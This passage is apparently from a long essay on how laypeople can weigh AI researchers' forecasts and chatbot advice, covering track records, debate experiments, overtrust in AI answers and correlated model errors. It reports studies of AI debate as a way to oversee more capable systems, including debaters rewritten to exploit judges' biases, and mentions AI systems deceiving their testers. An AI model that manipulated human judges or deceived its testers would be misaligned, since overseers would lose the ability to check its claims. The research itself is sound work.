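Suppose the voter finds that the more worried of his two researchers has predicted AI test scores very accurately for five years. That is evidence that she understands how fast AI is improving. But her record contains almost nothing about whether capable systems would act against human interests or whether people would fail to stop them.

People who agree about AI test scores can draw opposite conclusions from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who coauthored *AI 2027* and expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how well the scores reflect AI's ability to do real work, so new scores won't settle their disagreement.

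A researcher's forecasting record is more useful for judging his estimate of the risk from AI when that estimate depends on a claim about the near future. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at one in a thousand because he expects AI progress to stall. Every year in which progress beats his forecasts then counts against his risk estimate too. If he gives that number because he thinks capable AI will be easy to control, those years count for much less. A non-expert therefore has to find out why each researcher holds his view, and then check his record on that point.

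The voter will learn little about who is right by waiting. Suppose the risk is the same in each of the next thirty years. If the worried researcher is right about the one in five chance of catastrophe, there is about a 93% chance that the first ten years will pass without one. If the skeptic is right, the chance is about 99.97%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favor the skeptic by a ratio of only 1.08. If the voter began 70% confident in the skeptic, he would end up about 72% confident.

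Small probabilities are hard to check even when there are many questions. If one forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none happens, the likelihood ratio favors the second forecaster by about 2.5 to 1. That is smaller than the ratio favoring the experts from the Olympiad question alone. There also aren't 100 separate AI catastrophes to ask about.

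Without feedback, unreasonable estimates go uncorrected. In the institute's public survey about human extinction, the median answer fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when people were shown different examples and asked to answer in odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, as one of the institute's employees argued, but the tournament didn't test this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending the methods that work for short-term forecasts to long-term ones as an open problem.

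### Lucky forecasters

People usually hear about a forecaster after a spectacular success, and with enough forecasters, some will succeed by luck. Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI. Ten of them are skilled and are right 80% of the time, while the other 990 guess. About four of the skilled people and eleven of the guessers will get at least nine answers right. Someone with nine or ten right answers is therefore nearly three times as likely to be a lucky guesser as a skilled forecaster.

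An AI system can also rank first by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a forecaster's warning that, with enough attempts, one system will pass the human mark by chance. Metaculus (2026) scored 173 bots in its spring tournament, and the winner of such a large field probably owes part of its lead to luck. The voter can guard against this by choosing whom to follow and then counting only the forecasts they make after that.

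Luck can do more lasting damage when forecasters follow each other. Huang shows this in *Track Records* by simulating a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and predicts the next toss. Some learn from their tosses more accurately than others. All the scientists can see each other's complete records, and each also moves toward the average opinion of those with the best records. Some consult only the top 5%, and others consult up to half the community.

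Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists ignore each other's opinions. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs, the scientists who could see and use perfect records had less accurate beliefs about the coin, and the ones whom others consulted most were much less reliably the accurate ones.

This happens because some scientists have good early records through lucky tosses. Others copy them, errors included, and soon nearly everyone believes much the same thing. After that, you can't tell from the records who is right. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who predicts 70% will have an expected Brier score of 0.2100, compared with 0.2104 for someone who predicts 72%. It would take more than 8,000 tosses for the expected gap to be twice as large as its typical random variation.

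Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when scientists waited until round 51 to consult anyone, which gave the records time to become meaningful. It improved only a little when half of the scientists chose whom to consult at random, because those scientists sometimes consulted people who were bad at the task. A related model by Bruner and Holman gave a more hopeful result. Its scientists learned slowly whom to trust, which gave them a long time to explore, and the less reliable ones ended up consulting the more reliable ones.

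Everyone in Huang's model does their own research, so the model does not directly describe a novice. A voter who only listens cannot spread errors among the experts. But the commentators he listens to read each other, and one who became famous for a single good call may have influenced many of the others. It would therefore help the voter to know which forecasts people made before they saw anyone else's. Huang doubts that people can usually wait for long track records, and the voter can't, because his election comes before the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.

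## Judging sources by the quality of their arguments

A voter deciding which of two AI researchers to believe can't wait for a long track record, but he can watch them argue before the election. A woman who has asked two chatbots about a pain in her side can ask each one to defend its advice and criticize the other's. Whether this helps depends on how much people can learn from arguments about subjects they don't know.

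### Two ways to learn from an argument

Goldman distinguished two ways in which an expert's argument could justify a listener's belief. In *direct argumentative justification*, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion, so she accepts the conclusion because of the argument, regardless of who gave it. In *indirect argumentative justification*, she sees that one expert argues better than another and infers that he probably knows more, and that his conclusion is therefore more likely to be true.

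Judging experts' arguments directly is hard for a novice. She has to find the arguments, since a newspaper may report only the conclusions, and she has to understand the evidence. Even then, she can't check most of the premises herself. Suppose one researcher tells a voter that an AI system deceived its testers in an experiment, and that more capable systems would therefore deceive their makers. The voter may be able to confirm that the experiment took place. But if another researcher replies that the experiment shows nothing about future systems, the voter can't tell which of them is right.

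Goldman thought the indirect way more promising. He imagined a debate in which the first expert has an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the second offers, while the second never rebuts the first. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but a plausible explanation for the imbalance is that the first expert knows more. Goldman called this advantage "dialectical superiority" and said he meant more than debating skill.

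Goldman was much more cautious about judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply. A quick reply may show that an expert has already thought an objection through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem just as well informed. He cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a confident manner is an especially poor guide when people pay well for it, as they do when hiring expert witnesses.

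### When the better debater knows less

Grundmann argues that laypeople can't rely on their sense of what is convincing, because true scientific theories often seem absurd to them. They also can't rely on how well a source raises objections and answers questions, because a quack may do both as well as a real expert, or better. A novice could try to count only the good objections and the correct answers, but she would already need to be an expert to recognize them.

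This is a serious objection, but winning a debate is still sometimes evidence of knowing more. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the better-informed speaker wins. If two speakers have had similar practice and the one who knows more wins 70% of the time, a win has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3. If one of them is a professional campaigner who usually wins whether or not he knows more, the ratio is close to 1. So the voter can learn more from a debate between two professors than from one between a professor and an executive with years of media training.

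Chatbots make the problem worse. Goldman took one side's lack of a reply as a sign of the other side's expertise, but a chatbot can nearly always produce a fluent reply, whether or not it is right. If the woman gives each chatbot's answer to the other and asks for objections, she will probably get confident objections from both.

### Can readers spot a wrong answer?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which NEJM AI published in 2025, reports a test of whether people notice when medical advice is inaccurate. About 300 participants rated answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of them, and an AI model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers.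 (The average ratings were slightly higher, but not significantly so.)

The AI's high-accuracy answers did significantly better on most measures, so readers may have had some sense of quality. But they still put inaccurate advice level with a doctor's, so that sense offers little protection. Newer models make fewer mistakes than this old one, but nothing suggests that their remaining mistakes are easier to see.

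Many chatbots now also display steps of reasoning before they answer, which a novice can try to judge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment that had participants read chains of reasoning containing deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed more found fewer of the errors.

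Another experiment tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people know when to overrule it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that participants agreed with the AI's advice in 88.7% of decisions when they saw no reasoning and 90.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Researchers then gave them a relevant fact and told them that the AI did not have it. Agreement fell, as it should have, but only to 81.7% among those who saw extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3% among those who saw none. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as extensive reasoning. The differences are small, but participants who saw reasoning were less likely to overrule the AI when they had information it lacked.

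Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, try to explain why displayed reasoning has this effect, using a conceptual argument based on other people's experiments. Steps such as "I initially assume X, but" resemble a person deliberating, so users come to treat the system as something that thinks. Users who also believe that it knows more than they do are then ready to defer to it. But the steps may not show how the system reached its answer, and many products display only a summary of them. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

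A novice can still use a chatbot's reasoning, because it may contain claims she is able to check. If a woman reads that the chatbot has assumed she has never had a kidney stone, and she had one last year, she can catch an error that a urologist reading the same text would miss. So she should check the reasoning for mistakes about her own situation, and give it little credit for sounding thoughtful.

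### What people go by when they choose an AI adviser

Two studies from November 2026 looked at which advisers people prefer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values, then built three AI advisers for each person. Each participant saw eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favored, but for reasons the person cared less about. Another appealed to the person's main value but recommended the opposite option. The third recommended the favored option and appealed to the person's main value.

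When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision and 8 points more often than the one that shared both. So people did not simply want to hear their own conclusion repeated. When they chose an adviser for new tasks, however, their preference shifted toward the one that shared both. The share who rejected all three advisers rose as the tasks gave the AI more control, from 12% when it would only give advice to 38% when it would act for them.

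These dilemmas have no correct answers, so nobody can say whether people chose well. Choosing an adviser who shares your values makes sense when you are deciding whether to take a promotion, but not when you want to know whether a pain comes from a kidney stone.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI adviser with human ones. Participants decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won a £97 lottery prize. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion. The study's 572 participants included the human advisers.

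Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI adviser scored higher than about four in five of the humans. But the AI's advice did not detectably change how much people donated. The average donation was £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

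The AI also wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from a human adviser, and gave more facts and reasons. It agreed with people more often too. The study can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the ratings, but a person who picks whichever chatbot seems more trustworthy may be picking the one that writes more.

### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

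Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a person could supervise AI systems that know more than she does by having two of them debate while she judges. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. If so, a novice could learn more from a debate than from reading the two answers separately.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judges could not see it. Software marked each quotation that really appeared in the story.

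People who saw only a question about a story and two possible answers chose correctly 60% of the time. After reading a debate, they were right 88% of the time, close to the 89% that earlier readers with access to the stories had scored on similar hard questions. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, they were right 78% of the time. Khan and colleagues also used AI models as judges. These judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more, but they became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

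These were favorable conditions. The researchers had trained the human judges and kept 21 of the 30 they recruited. The judges could also rely on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could have made up a different story and the judge would have had no way to tell.

Two later studies tested debate under harder conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. The AI debaters cited published sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic,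 and the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

| Experiment | Right without help | Right after a debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 60% (61% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 49% (51% before) |

Debate helped in all three, but much less in the second, and in the third it left people right only slightly more often than chance. The percentages imply that about 92 people read the debates in the third, and that many people guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Before the debates, they were right less than 50% of the time, so debates that only left them guessing at random would have produced about half of the gain.

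In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, being persuaded by the single AI adviser was only weak evidence that it was right. When the adviser disagreed with people, it changed their minds 75% of the time if they were wrong and 51% of the time if they were right. Being persuaded therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of the adviser being right. If you thought the adviser was as likely to be wrong as right, finding its argument convincing should make you only about 60% confident in it.

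### When debate misleads

People judging a debate can also favor the side with the better style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective puzzle. Two AIs argued from the same pool of facts, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit common biases. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

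The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to manipulation chosen for its effectiveness. But only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used the manipulative style, and those who did were less likely to believe that side.

Speaking order mattered even more. People picked the real culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when she spoke second. A reader can't simply correct for this by favoring the second speaker, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that the second debater had an advantage in debates on questions of opinion.

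In the detective experiment, participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. This fits the other experiments, where debate helped most when judges had quotations they could rely on. But people who look for physical evidence may be more careful and would have done better anyway. The other experiments also differed in their topics and judges, so the pattern is only suggestive.

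In most of these experiments, the right and wrong answers had equally able defenders, and a single adviser was wrong about half the time. A good chatbot's first answer, by contrast, is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested several simple ways of helping people judge the answers of a model they had been told was usually but not always correct. None gave an overall advantage, but in one of the paper's two studies, showing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

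Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and a non-expert who reads the case for the other answer rejects half of the chatbot's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. The non-expert would correct five mistakes and make nine new ones. So non-experts should not reject an answer from a source with a good record because of a lively argument against it, unless the argument contains something they can check.

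*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this advice, although the judges were AI models and the tasks were code and logic problems. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tried to verify the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The woman could therefore ask one chatbot for its strongest objection to the other's advice and look up the claims it makes, without having to judge a long exchange.

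She could also ask a third chatbot to judge, but this is not dependable. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

### Listening to a debate about AI risk

A voter can still learn several things from a debate about AI catastrophe, but he has less information than the judges in these experiments because nobody can check which side is right. The debaters are also unlikely to agree, since months of argument in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed few minds.

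A voter who follows a debate between two AI researchers can find out where they disagree. If both expect very powerful AI within thirty years and differ only on whether people could control it, he can ignore their disputes about test scores. He can also use the claims they both accept as premises. If the skeptic grants that current AI systems sometimes deceive their testers, even though this weakens his case, the voter has good reason to believe it without having to understand the experiments.

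Other signs concern the researchers' conduct. Grundmann, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, says laypeople can observe signs of dishonesty, such as misrepresenting other people's views and picking only favorable evidence. The voter can check for such signs without knowing any computer science.

**Whether a researcher reports opponents and evidence accurately.** The opponent is present and can say whether a summary of her view is fair, and the voter can look up quotations and survey results. In the 2022 tournament, for example, experts gave a much higher estimate of extinction risk than superforecasters did. A skeptic might mention only the superforecasters' estimate, and a worried researcher only the experts'. Both figures would be accurate, but a speaker who knew both and gave only one would be hiding the other, which the voter could find on the same page.

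Non-experts can check whether an expert answers direct questions. When asked about the chance of losing control of AI, an expert who says "I don't think anyone can put a number on that, because we have no comparable cases" has answered the question, but one who talks about the benefits of AI for medicine has not.

A non-expert can judge a researcher partly by whether he can say what would change his mind. People who disagree about the long run often expect much the same events next year, so he may honestly reply that nothing likely to happen soon would move him much. But he should still be able to describe some result that would, perhaps an experiment or an event ten years away. If he can't think of any possible evidence against his view, his confidence probably doesn't come from evidence.

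A voter learns more from seeing a bad sign of this kind than from not seeing one. Suppose 20% of careless commentators misquote an opponent in a debate, and 5% of careful ones do. Careless commentators are then 4 times as likely as careful ones to misquote an opponent, but careful ones are only about 1.2 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.80) to get through a debate without doing so. Grundmann makes the same point about honesty, since plenty of honest people are not experts.

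A misquotation is stronger evidence about the researcher's reliability than about the risk. The voter should trust that researcher's other claims less, but he shouldn't conclude that the view is false, because careless people sometimes defend true conclusions. He should look for a better advocate of the same view.

### Claims that lead to a page

Chatbots can misreport a source too, but the woman, unlike the voter, can ask a chatbot to link each claim to the page it came from. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also alerted people to possible errors.

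*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI-generated answers about a document. Some participants got only the document, some also got an explanation written by an AI, and some got the passages most relevant to the answer. Compared with the document alone, the explanation made people rely on the answers more and trust the AI more, while the passages made them rely on the answers less. The passages let readers check the answers for themselves instead of having to trust a further claim from an AI.

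Few people check the sources that AI systems link to. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click a link to check it. Without opening the link, a reader knows only that the chatbot produced one.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a CT scan to a woman and cites a hospital's guidance. She opens the page and finds that it recommends the scan only for patients with a fever, which she doesn't have. She can see that the page doesn't support the advice without knowing any urology. If the page does match the advice, she learns less, because the page could be wrong or out of date. But she can check who wrote it, which is easier than finding out why a chatbot answered as it did.

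The voter can trace claims to their sources in the same way, but he will not get as far. He can open the report behind a claim that an AI system deceived its testers, but a claim that there is a one in five chance of catastrophe rests only on the researcher's own judgment.

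## Agreement among experts and among AI systems

A voter who can't check a researcher's estimate of AI risk can still find out how many other researchers share it, and someone who doubts one chatbot's advice can ask two others. How much they learn from any agreement depends on how the sources came to agree.

### What a second source adds

Suppose again that the woman with the pain in her side thinks there is a 50% chance that she needs a scan. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a scan is needed, recommends one, so she raises her estimate to 80%. Then a second source also recommends a scan. Goldman used the likelihood ratio to work out whether a person should become more confident in cases like this.

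Let H be the claim that she needs the scan, X the first source's recommendation of one, and Y the second source's. The likelihood ratio for X and Y together splits into two parts (the upright bar means "if"):

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the ratio of 4 that she has already used. The second source contributes only the second bracket, which is how much more likely that source is to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second source is equally likely to agree either way, the bracket equals 1 and she should stay at 80%.

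Of 100 women in her position, the first source recommends a scan to 40 who need one and 10 who don't. The table shows how many of those 50 would get the same recommendation from different kinds of second source.

| Second source | Agrees if the scan is needed | Agrees if it is not | Women who hear "scan" twice | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 32 who need it, 2 who don't | 94% |
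| Partly dependent on the first | 90% | 60% | 36 who need it, 6 who don't | 86% |
| Blind follower of the first | 100% | 100% | 40 who need it, 10 who don't | 80% |
| Agrees 40% of the time regardless | 40% | 40% | 16 who need it, 4 who don't | 80% |

A blind follower is right exactly as often as the source it follows, so a good track record does not show that its agreement adds evidence. Goldman calls a source that is equally likely to agree whether or not the claim is true a *non-discriminating reflector*. His examples are a guru's devoted followers and people who pass on the same rumor.

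The independent source in the first row is *conditionally independent* of the first source, which means that once you know whether the scan is needed, learning one source's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. Such sources still agree often because both tend to be right. Two that are each right 80% of the time give the same answer to 68% of yes-or-no questions, so frequent agreement alone does not show that anyone is copying.

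Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. She may form her belief without relying on him, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or she may listen to his reasons, look for objections he had not considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. In both cases, she might have noticed if he was wrong.

So the larger group can provide weaker evidence. Suppose eleven researchers accept a claim, but ten of them copy the eleventh, while three others reject it after separate investigations. If each of the four who did their own work is right 80% of the time, the eleven together supply a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the claim, and the three supply 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 against it. A non-expert who knew all this and started at 50% confidence should be 94% confident that the claim is false. Goldman's own example is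 that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

A novice rarely knows which experts copied others. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts' opinions as independent until they have evidence otherwise, which would let them simply count how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often share influences even when they haven't influenced each other directly. He seems right, but a novice need not treat every group as a single opinion. She can ask how likely the members would have been to object if the claim were false.

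### Do followers ever count?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Coady objects that followers may have chosen their leader well. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he imagines sensible people who all believe a certain weather forecaster. They may know little about weather and still be good judges of forecasters, so their agreement is evidence that this forecaster is worth believing.

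Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, they know which colleagues do good work, so a layperson still has reason to side with the majority.

A numerical example shows how much difference the objection makes. Suppose the woman thinks her first source is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Its recommendation raises her belief that she needs the scan from 50% to 65%. She then learns that a friend, who follows 90% of good sources and 30% of useless ones, has decided to follow this one. The chance that the source is good rises from 50% to 75%, and her belief that she needs the scan rises to about 73%.

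The friend's agreement counts as evidence even though the friend knows no medicine and copies the answer. But it also satisfies Goldman's condition, because from the woman's point of view the friend is more likely to agree when the claim is true. Good sources are more often right, and the friend more often follows good sources. Coady therefore refutes the idea that followers add nothing, but not Goldman's formula. A thousand friends like this one could at most convince her that the source is good, which would raise her confidence in the claim to 80%, whereas a thousand independent sources could make her nearly certain.

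Lackey objects that the opinions of experts who rely on a colleague while using their own judgment add support for a claim, even when those opinions rest completely on the colleague's word. These experts assess whether the colleague is reliable, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, accepts most of her verdicts on particular cases but defends the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing. He counts one opinion as completely dependent on another if someone who knew how both people form their opinions could have predicted it from the other with certainty. In one of his examples, a student copies a classmate's exam answers but double-checks them, with a 50% chance of catching each mistake. If the woman's second source worked like this student, it would agree with the first in all 40 cases where the first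 was right and in 5 of the 10 where it was wrong, so agreement would raise her belief to 40 ÷ 45, or 89%. If the double-checker never changes an answer, agreement is certain in advance and adds nothing.

Barnett also shows that opinions can depend on each other even when nobody copies. Suppose millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is 90% reliable and that nobody can misapply. One person uses an equally reliable method, judging by head movements, and disagrees with them all. Each answer is then 50% likely to be right. The millions count as one opinion, even if they never met, because using the same method guaranteed that they would agree. This example matters most for AI, because systems from different companies can make the same mistakes without copying each other.

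### Asking several chatbots

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies.

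For yes-or-no advice, what matters is whether two chatbots are wrong on the same questions. If each is wrong a fraction p of the time, the chance that both are wrong is:

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports tests in which three leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better. They were 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With that correlation, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. When two such judges agree, they are right about 95% of the time, which is only slightly better than one judge alone (92%) and well short of two independent judges who agree (99%).

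More models add less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli converted the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if the models were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent models. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included questions on which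 people disagreed. The panel was worth a similar number of votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By Kohli's formula, asking all three is equivalent to getting about 1.2 independent opinions. The same paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from a different study with different questions.

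Choosing chatbots from different companies may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online products, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. But the three leading models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were about as correlated as models from a single company. Lower correlation also may not matter much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how often pairs of models accept the same false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading verdicts, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false verdicts fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared false verdicts ranged from 0.5%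 to 29% across individual pairs, so a user gains more by choosing an accurate second chatbot than by choosing one from another company.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option, which outvoted the right one. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, a panel of 21 judges did better than any of its members, although by Kohli's formula it was worth only 2.6 votes. So a user may do well to follow a single chatbot if she knows which one has the best record on her kind of question, but otherwise a vote makes more sense.

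### Asking one chatbot repeatedly

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. Repeating the question shows which answer it usually gives, but five matching answers still come from a single source. Barnett describes a similar case, "noisy copying", in which a student copies a classmate's answer unless a die lands on six, in which case the student writes the opposite. If you already know the classmate's answer, you learn only whether the die landed on six from the student's.

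A chatbot's consistency is some evidence that it is right, but not much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers collected by a class of 53 people, who asked models each of their hard questions 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its attempts at graduate-level science questions, and those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time. A smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong in 28% of such cases. These models are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but a user still can't tell from repetition alone whether a consistent answer is right.

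Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. In Ding's data, consistency was a better guide on competition math, where any whole number from 0 to 999 could be the answer, than on questions with four options. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that models with weakly correlated errors scatter their wrong answers, so the most common answer tends to be right. If two chatbots separately calculate that a loan will cost $11,483 in interest, they are unlikely to have reached the same wrong figure by chance. But if both misread the terms in the same way, they will agree on a wrong figure.

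### Why models share mistakes

Models learn from much of the same text, so a misconception that is common on the web can reach all of them. Companies also use similar designs and training methods, and some train new models partly on the output of older ones. Chatbots that search the web may find the same page. If two chatbots recommend a scan because they read the same outdated guideline, their agreement is not independent evidence that the scan is needed.

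Some questions are harder than others, and this alone makes models fail on the same ones. Kohli tested this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them. In the main test, difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would achieve, or 14% with finer groups. The *Colombian Law* paper attributes shared failures to attractive wrong options, which most of the failing models choose.

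Mistakes in test answer keys may be another, less worrying cause of the high correlation among accurate models. Every good model will "fail" a question with a wrong key in the same way, and as models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors. This could exaggerate how often the best models share real mistakes, but someone seeking advice has no answer key and can't tell whether the models agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

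### When chatbots disagree

A second source's disagreement should change a person's belief more than its agreement. The partly dependent source described earlier agrees with the first 90% of the time if the scan is needed and 60% of the time if it isn't. Its agreement raises the woman's belief that she needs the scan only from 80% to 86%. Among 50 women in her position, 40 need the scan and 10 don't, and the second source would disagree with the first for 4 women in each group. Its disagreement therefore lowers her belief to 50%.

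When two judges who are each right 92% of the time disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so each answer has a 50% chance of being right unless the woman has some other reason to prefer one. The *Colombian Law* paper also found that errors concentrate on questions where models give mixed answers. She should treat conflicting advice from two chatbots as a reason to see a doctor.

But agreement between two judges is only weak evidence that they are right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second judge disagrees in only about 40% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

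Disagreement also doesn't show which source is mistaken. In the renal colic test described at the start, two of the three chatbots agreed on a CT scan that the medical panel rejected, so anyone who followed the majority would have chosen the wrong option.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. The woman could do the same by asking in one chat whether someone with her symptoms needs a scan and in another whether such a person can safely go without one.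 If a chatbot says yes to both, she should not rely on either answer, though consistent answers may also be wrong.

If a patient has already asked two chatbots, a doctor who examines her adds more than a third chatbot would, because the examination gives him evidence the chatbots lack. But he is less useful as a check if he asks a chatbot before making up his mind.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

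Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. They ask respondents to divide 100% probability among the possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The options range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
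|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

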